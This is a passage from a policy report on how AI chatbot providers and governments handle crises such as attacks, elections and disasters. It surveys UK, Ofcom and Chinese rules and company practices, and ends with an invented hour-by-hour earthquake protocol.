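The Forum could fill the gap by adding a fourth category for misuse connected to an unfolding event. It plans to refine its sharing over time, and in 2026 it published a progress update and an issue brief on incident reporting and response. It does not appear to have announced a channel for public crises. Members would also need staff on duty at night. xAI, the company behind Grok, is not among the Future of Life Institute's examples of signatories, and a crisis channel without it would miss many of the mistakes that prompted the proposal.

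### How officials and companies have responded

Neither the British government nor any AI company appears to have publicly accepted the recommendations. The minister's answer in June mentioned two related projects, a Deepfake Detection Challenge and a planned AI Labelling Taskforce. Both might help people identify AI-made files, but neither would establish who responds in the hours after an attack.

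Since then, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, has abolished the department responsible, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and divided its work. He did so in his first week in office, and the culture department took over online safety. *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defense and security think tank, welcomes the change because seven departments had shared responsibility for information threats. It also calls for a dedicated body, comparable to the National Cyber Security Centre, that would detect and assess such threats, have the authority to warn the public quickly, and let companies share what they know. Such a body could hold the severity thresholds, although the government may be slow to begin another reorganization so soon after this one.

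Ofcom decided on its crisis measures for platforms in June 2026, four months after the Turing report. Demos, Full Fact and a parliamentary committee were among those who had wanted the measures to address misinformation, including on generative AI services. Ofcom refused because its codes can deal only with illegal content and content harmful to children. For the same reason, it left out environmental disasters and pandemics that have no direct link to such content. The British rules would therefore not cover a chatbot that gave false directions after an earthquake.

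Cost does not explain why AI companies lack a crisis plan, because writing one is cheap. Ofcom's estimates for a large platform add up to between £14,400 and £47,000 for writing a protocol, training a team, opening a police channel and reviewing one crisis afterward. Those figures exclude the time of moderators who move from other work, and an AI company would also have to build features such as live warnings.

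### Elections, the event that companies do prepare for

AI companies already change their products for elections. Google has narrowed what Gemini will answer, OpenAI has its cartoon rule, and Anthropic added a banner for the French snap election. An election has a known date and an official body that publishes most of the facts voters need, but forgers also know the date. CETaS describes attempts to lower turnout during the 2025 elections, as well as data-poisoning attacks on chatbots.

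Election night is the closest parallel to a crisis, because millions of people want a result that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI reported that on the day of the 2024 US election and the day after, about two million ChatGPT answers advised people to check news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters. The rule covered only one kind of question and directed users to useful sources. A provider could apply the same rule to questions about a suspect's name after an attack.

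Preparation has not made chatbots' answers reliable. Before the US midterms in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on voting questions. NPR reported that 14% of their October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot got the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

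Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic suggested that some safeguards had been inactive on its developer interface, but the nonprofit disputed that this explained the errors. Anthropic's explanation would mean that its safeguards did not reach people who use Claude through other companies' products, while the nonprofit's objection would mean that they did not work well even in Anthropic's own app. A crisis protocol therefore has to name the products it covers, and the company should test each one beforehand.

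Demos' *Electoral Hallucinations* also found AI services unreliable when it tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election. It urged the government to close the regulatory gap. A one-day test can't show whether answers improve as a vote approaches, but it resembles the experience of someone who asks once and acts on the reply.

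### China's permanent duty

China requires providers to act on illegal content whether or not there is a crisis. Under Article 14 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it and remove it. The provider must also correct the model, for instance through further training, and report the content to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law with the service, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and report the activity.

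The Chinese rule settles several questions that the British proposals leave open. The duty applies without anyone declaring an emergency, and it is the same for every provider that offers its service to the public in China. But it starts when the provider discovers the content, so it does little about a fake that the provider never noticed. In July 2026, almost three years after the rule took effect, the fake Nansha Bridge video was circulating with ByteDance's watermark.

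The bigger problem is that "illegal" covers so much. The measures also forbid false and harmful information that other Chinese laws prohibit, and the authorities interpret those laws. Officials who prefer to call a dam breach an "opening" can treat an accurate description as a rumor, and a provider that reports promptly would then be reporting the person who wrote it. The duty also has no expiry rule. A democratic government could require providers to act promptly but limit the duty to a few specified harms, such as fake evacuation orders, and let users appeal to a court.

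### What the companies publish now

None of the five companies behind the best-known Western chatbots appears to have published a general plan for unexpected crises. OpenAI publishes rules on elections, police referrals and how much detail ChatGPT gives about past mass attacks, but none of these would apply to an earthquake. Google offers a public detector for its watermark. A month after the Trump shooting, it explained in a letter to a senator why autocomplete had left out the event.

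Anthropic publishes the instructions in its app, so outsiders could at least see a crisis notice once it had been added. The Future of Life Institute also lists Anthropic's misuse reports from March and August 2025, and a web page counting banned accounts, appeals and law enforcement requests. These cover past enforcement, and users can't tell from them what the company would do in the future. Microsoft's assurance about Copilot concerned elections. xAI gave no explanation for Grok's errors after the Bondi Beach attack, and X's rule about AI-made war videos does not cover what Grok tells people.

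Some of these companies may have internal plans, as Meta does for its platforms. But if a plan is secret, nobody outside can check whether the company followed it, or ask why it treated two similar disasters differently.

### An invented earthquake, hour by hour

Suppose a magnitude 7.2 earthquake strikes at 02:10 near a coastal city of 400,000 people. A provider in another country runs a chatbot and an image generator that many residents use. Its written protocol combines the Turing proposals with safeguards drawn from the earlier cases. The provider's log might look like this.

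| Time after the quake | Decision, and who makes it | Who is told | Evidence recorded | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | Software forces a search for questions about the city, shows a live warning and lists the emergency number | The company's duty officer | The entry in the seismological agency's public feed | After 24 hours |
| 55 minutes | The duty officer adds a notice about the quake to the system prompt | API customers and the national disaster agency | The agency's bulletin and 20 test answers | After 24 hours |
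| 80 minutes | The duty officer lets the chatbot pass on unconfirmed reports that the sea has drawn back | The disaster agency | The posts and the exact wording of the answer | When the agency confirms or rules out a tsunami |
| 3 hours | The duty officer and a second manager replace realistic pictures of the damage with sketches | Each user affected, and other providers | A random 100 requests, of which 38 look deceptive | After 24 hours |
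| 6 hours | The company refuses a ministry's request to block claims about a collapsed school | The ministry | The request and the reply | Not applicable |
| 24 hours | The duty officer renews the search rule, warning and notice, and ends the sketches | API customers | A random 100 of the requests that got sketches, of which 46 look deceptive | After another 48 hours |
| 60 hours | After a strong aftershock, software starts a new 24-hour period for the search rule and the warning | The duty officer | The new entry in the feed | At 84 hours |
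| 30 days | The company publishes an account of its decisions | Everyone | The log itself | Not applicable |

The dispute in the first row is whether software should be allowed to declare a crisis. The argument for allowing it is that software is fast, and a false alarm would do little harm because these measures block nothing. But software can act only on events that some agency reports in a form it can read. Agencies report earthquakes this way almost everywhere, but none do so for a massacre in a remote district, so the places with the best instruments would get the fastest protection. Staff could add other events by hand, but protection would then depend again on whose disasters they notice. Leaving the declaration to governments would not solve this, since some would rather hide a disaster.

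The provider would also have to decide how the notice at 55 minutes applies to products that customers build on its model. If it applies to all of them automatically, a travel assistant will stop denying that the earthquake happened, but characters in a video game may start discussing it. If customers have to opt in, most will probably be asleep and won't do so in time. The provider could apply the notice by default to products that already search the web, and publish the text for everyone else.

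At 80 minutes, the duty officer has to decide whether to rely on residents' posts while the authorities are silent. After the 2010 earthquake in Chile, the residents were right and the authorities were slow. The disaster agency may object that a foreign company is setting off evacuations, and people can die on dark roads during a false alarm. The company can defend relaying the residents' warnings if the AI's answer says plainly that the agency has not confirmed a tsunami. The protocol should settle this exception in advance, because an officer working alone at that hour is likely to choose the option she can't be blamed for.

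By the third hour, people are requesting realistic pictures of the ruined city 900 times an hour instead of the usual 3. That rise alone would not justify a filter, so staff read a sample. With 38% of requests deceptive and the same filter error rates as in the invented flood, about 83% of the requests the filter changed would be deceptive. A fair objection is that staff can't judge a stranger's intentions from one sentence. The company would also like to tell its competitors what forgers are asking for, but the Frontier Model Forum has no category for that. It could share counts and fingerprints of known fakes. It is less clear whether it may share the prompts, because they are users' own words.

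The ministry's request, six hours into the crisis, concerns a new school that collapsed. Parents have posted photographs of the ruins and blame cheap concrete, and officials call this a rumor that endangers public order. The chatbot can say that parents report the collapse and that investigators haven't established the cause. People disagree about when the company should reveal the request. If the company publishes it that day, the ministry may stop sending its list of open shelters. If it waits a month, users won't know during that time that the government tried to influence the chatbot's answers. A separate contact for shelter information, outside the ministry that handles the press, would make it easier to publish at once.

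Every measure lapses after 24 hours unless somebody renews it. In the sample of requests that got sketches, fewer than half look deceptive, so the officer switches the filter off. The one-half threshold is arbitrary. A relief agency overwhelmed by false pictures might accept a filter that is wrong two times in three, and a local satirist might not accept one that is wrong one time in five. People will also disagree about who should approve a renewal. The officer knows the situation best, but she may be reluctant to admit that her own filter is no longer needed, so a second person should at least have to agree.

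Under the protocol's expiry rule, a strong aftershock, such as the one at 60 hours, restarts only the measures that block nothing. Restarting the filter would require new evidence. Without any restart, the warning would disappear on the third night, while people were asking whether another building had fallen. Restarting every safeguard after each tremor, however, could keep them all running for months. Ofcom treats a platform crisis as over after 90 days at the latest, and expects any changes still needed by then to become part of normal operations. For a chatbot, 90 days of forced searches would be harmless, but filtering pictures for 90 days would restrict them throughout the period when residents argue about rebuilding.

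The last choice in dispute is what the company should publish after 30 days. Ofcom suggests that a platform log the reason for each decision, when it was made and the team responsible, but the company can keep the log private unless the regulator asks for it. If the company published everything, forgers could learn how many suspicious requests it takes to switch on the filter, but without the numbers, residents could not find out how many honest requests the company answered with sketches or whether the tsunami warning went out in time. The company could publish its decisions and error rates in full and show the exact trigger levels only to an outside auditor. It would then have to agree with its critics on an auditor.
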